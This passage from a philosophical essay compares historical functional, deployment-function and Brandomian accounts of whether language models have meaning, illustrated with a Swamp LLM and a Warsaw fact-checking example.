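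A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes to replace these historical functions with "deployment functions". A system has such a function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A part of the system has one if it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows how. For example, Roman concrete lasted well in seawater because certain minerals in it formed structures that resisted cracking. The Romans could not have known this, but on this account forming those structures was still the minerals' function. Similarly, a state in a chatbot could represent where Poland's capital is because carrying this information helps the chatbot answer people's questions.

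This proposal gives both of Søgaard's files the same content if people use them for the same purpose, and it gives the Swamp LLM content as soon as someone uses it to answer questions. It also suits engineers, who usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails at its present job. But the content then depends on people's intentions, which already have content. The content of a shopping list depends on them in the same way, although the machine's content belongs to states that no user has ever seen. The proposal may be a good account of machines, but it could not explain how intentionality began.

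### Where the two accounts fit among the standard positions

Søgaard classifies views about language models by the kind of meaning they attribute. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to one another, and referential semantics concerns how they relate to the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth. His scheme does not include Brandom, but the table shows what Brandom and a historical functional theorist could each say about every position.

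| Position | Historical functional theory | Brandom's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have syntax and no semantics | True of a Swamp LLM when it first appears | True of any system that merely reproduces patterns of words |
| 2. They have only inferential semantics | Possible, if training favoured only relations among words | Doubtful, because he thinks there is no inference without reference |
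| 3. They also refer, because their internal structure matches the world | The match counts only if training kept it because it was useful | A match does not commit anyone to a claim |
| 4. They also refer, because they belong to chains of communication | The chain provides information but not yet a function | The practice gives words their content, but a speaker must also be answerable |
| 5. Only chatbots refer, because of human feedback | Close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument | Feedback matters only if it helps make the chatbot answerable |
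| 6. All these models refer, through both internal structure and external links | Acceptable if their training also provides the right functions | Still leaves out commitment and entitlement |

Søgaard places Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth position, which fits their main argument but not their later suggestion about board games. He defends the sixth himself. Part of his evidence is that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by comparing how models arrange the words of two languages, without giving the models any translations. He thinks this would be impossible if models had only inferential semantics. But similarities in how speakers of the two languages use their words could also explain it.

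Søgaard also uses "inferential" differently from Brandom. For Søgaard, a model has inferential semantics if it has a sufficiently broad internal map of how concepts are related. Brandom could accept that a model has such a map and still deny that it makes inferences, because on his account a person who infers something takes on a commitment.

### One model and one sentence

Suppose developers tune a chatbot for factual accuracy and then run it on ten thousand quiz questions. One of its answers is "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". A program marks the answers and then deletes them. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the internal state that led to this answer may well refer to Warsaw. On Brandom's view, the chatbot has not asserted anything, because nobody will rely on the answer or ask for a reason, and the chatbot will never have to stand by it.

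Suppose the same weights had come about by accident, as in the Swamp LLM. A publisher of school atlases puts this model into an agent that keeps a log, and uses the agent to check facts. The agent tells an editor that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and cites a government website. It objects when a colleague writes "Kraków", and it withdraws its claims when someone shows they are wrong. If the agent meets Brandom's conditions, it has made a claim about Warsaw, but on the historical theory nothing in the model refers to Warsaw, at least on the agent's first day of use.

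This second case may be harder for Brandom than it looks. To escape the charge of circularity, he had to allow the first human scorekeepers perceptual states whose content did not come from discursive practice. If he requires such states of a machine, and only a history of selection can give them content, then the accidental model cannot keep score until it has learned something. He could avoid this by saying that a machine only has to respond in the right ways, whatever explains its responses.

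The gap in the second case would probably close with time. If the publisher's corrections change the model's weights, or if the agent keeps the notes that prove useful and drops the others, something like selection has begun. In the quiz case, by contrast, another ten thousand questions might improve the chatbot's states but would not make the chatbot answerable to anyone.

A machine that satisfied both accounts might still have an inner state whose content differed from that of the sentence it produced. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's training history may be so unlike ours that its states represent features of the world for which we have no concepts. For example, the state behind "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" might track where most Polish political news comes from. On Brandom's account, the machine would have claimed that Warsaw is the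 capital whatever its inner state tracked.
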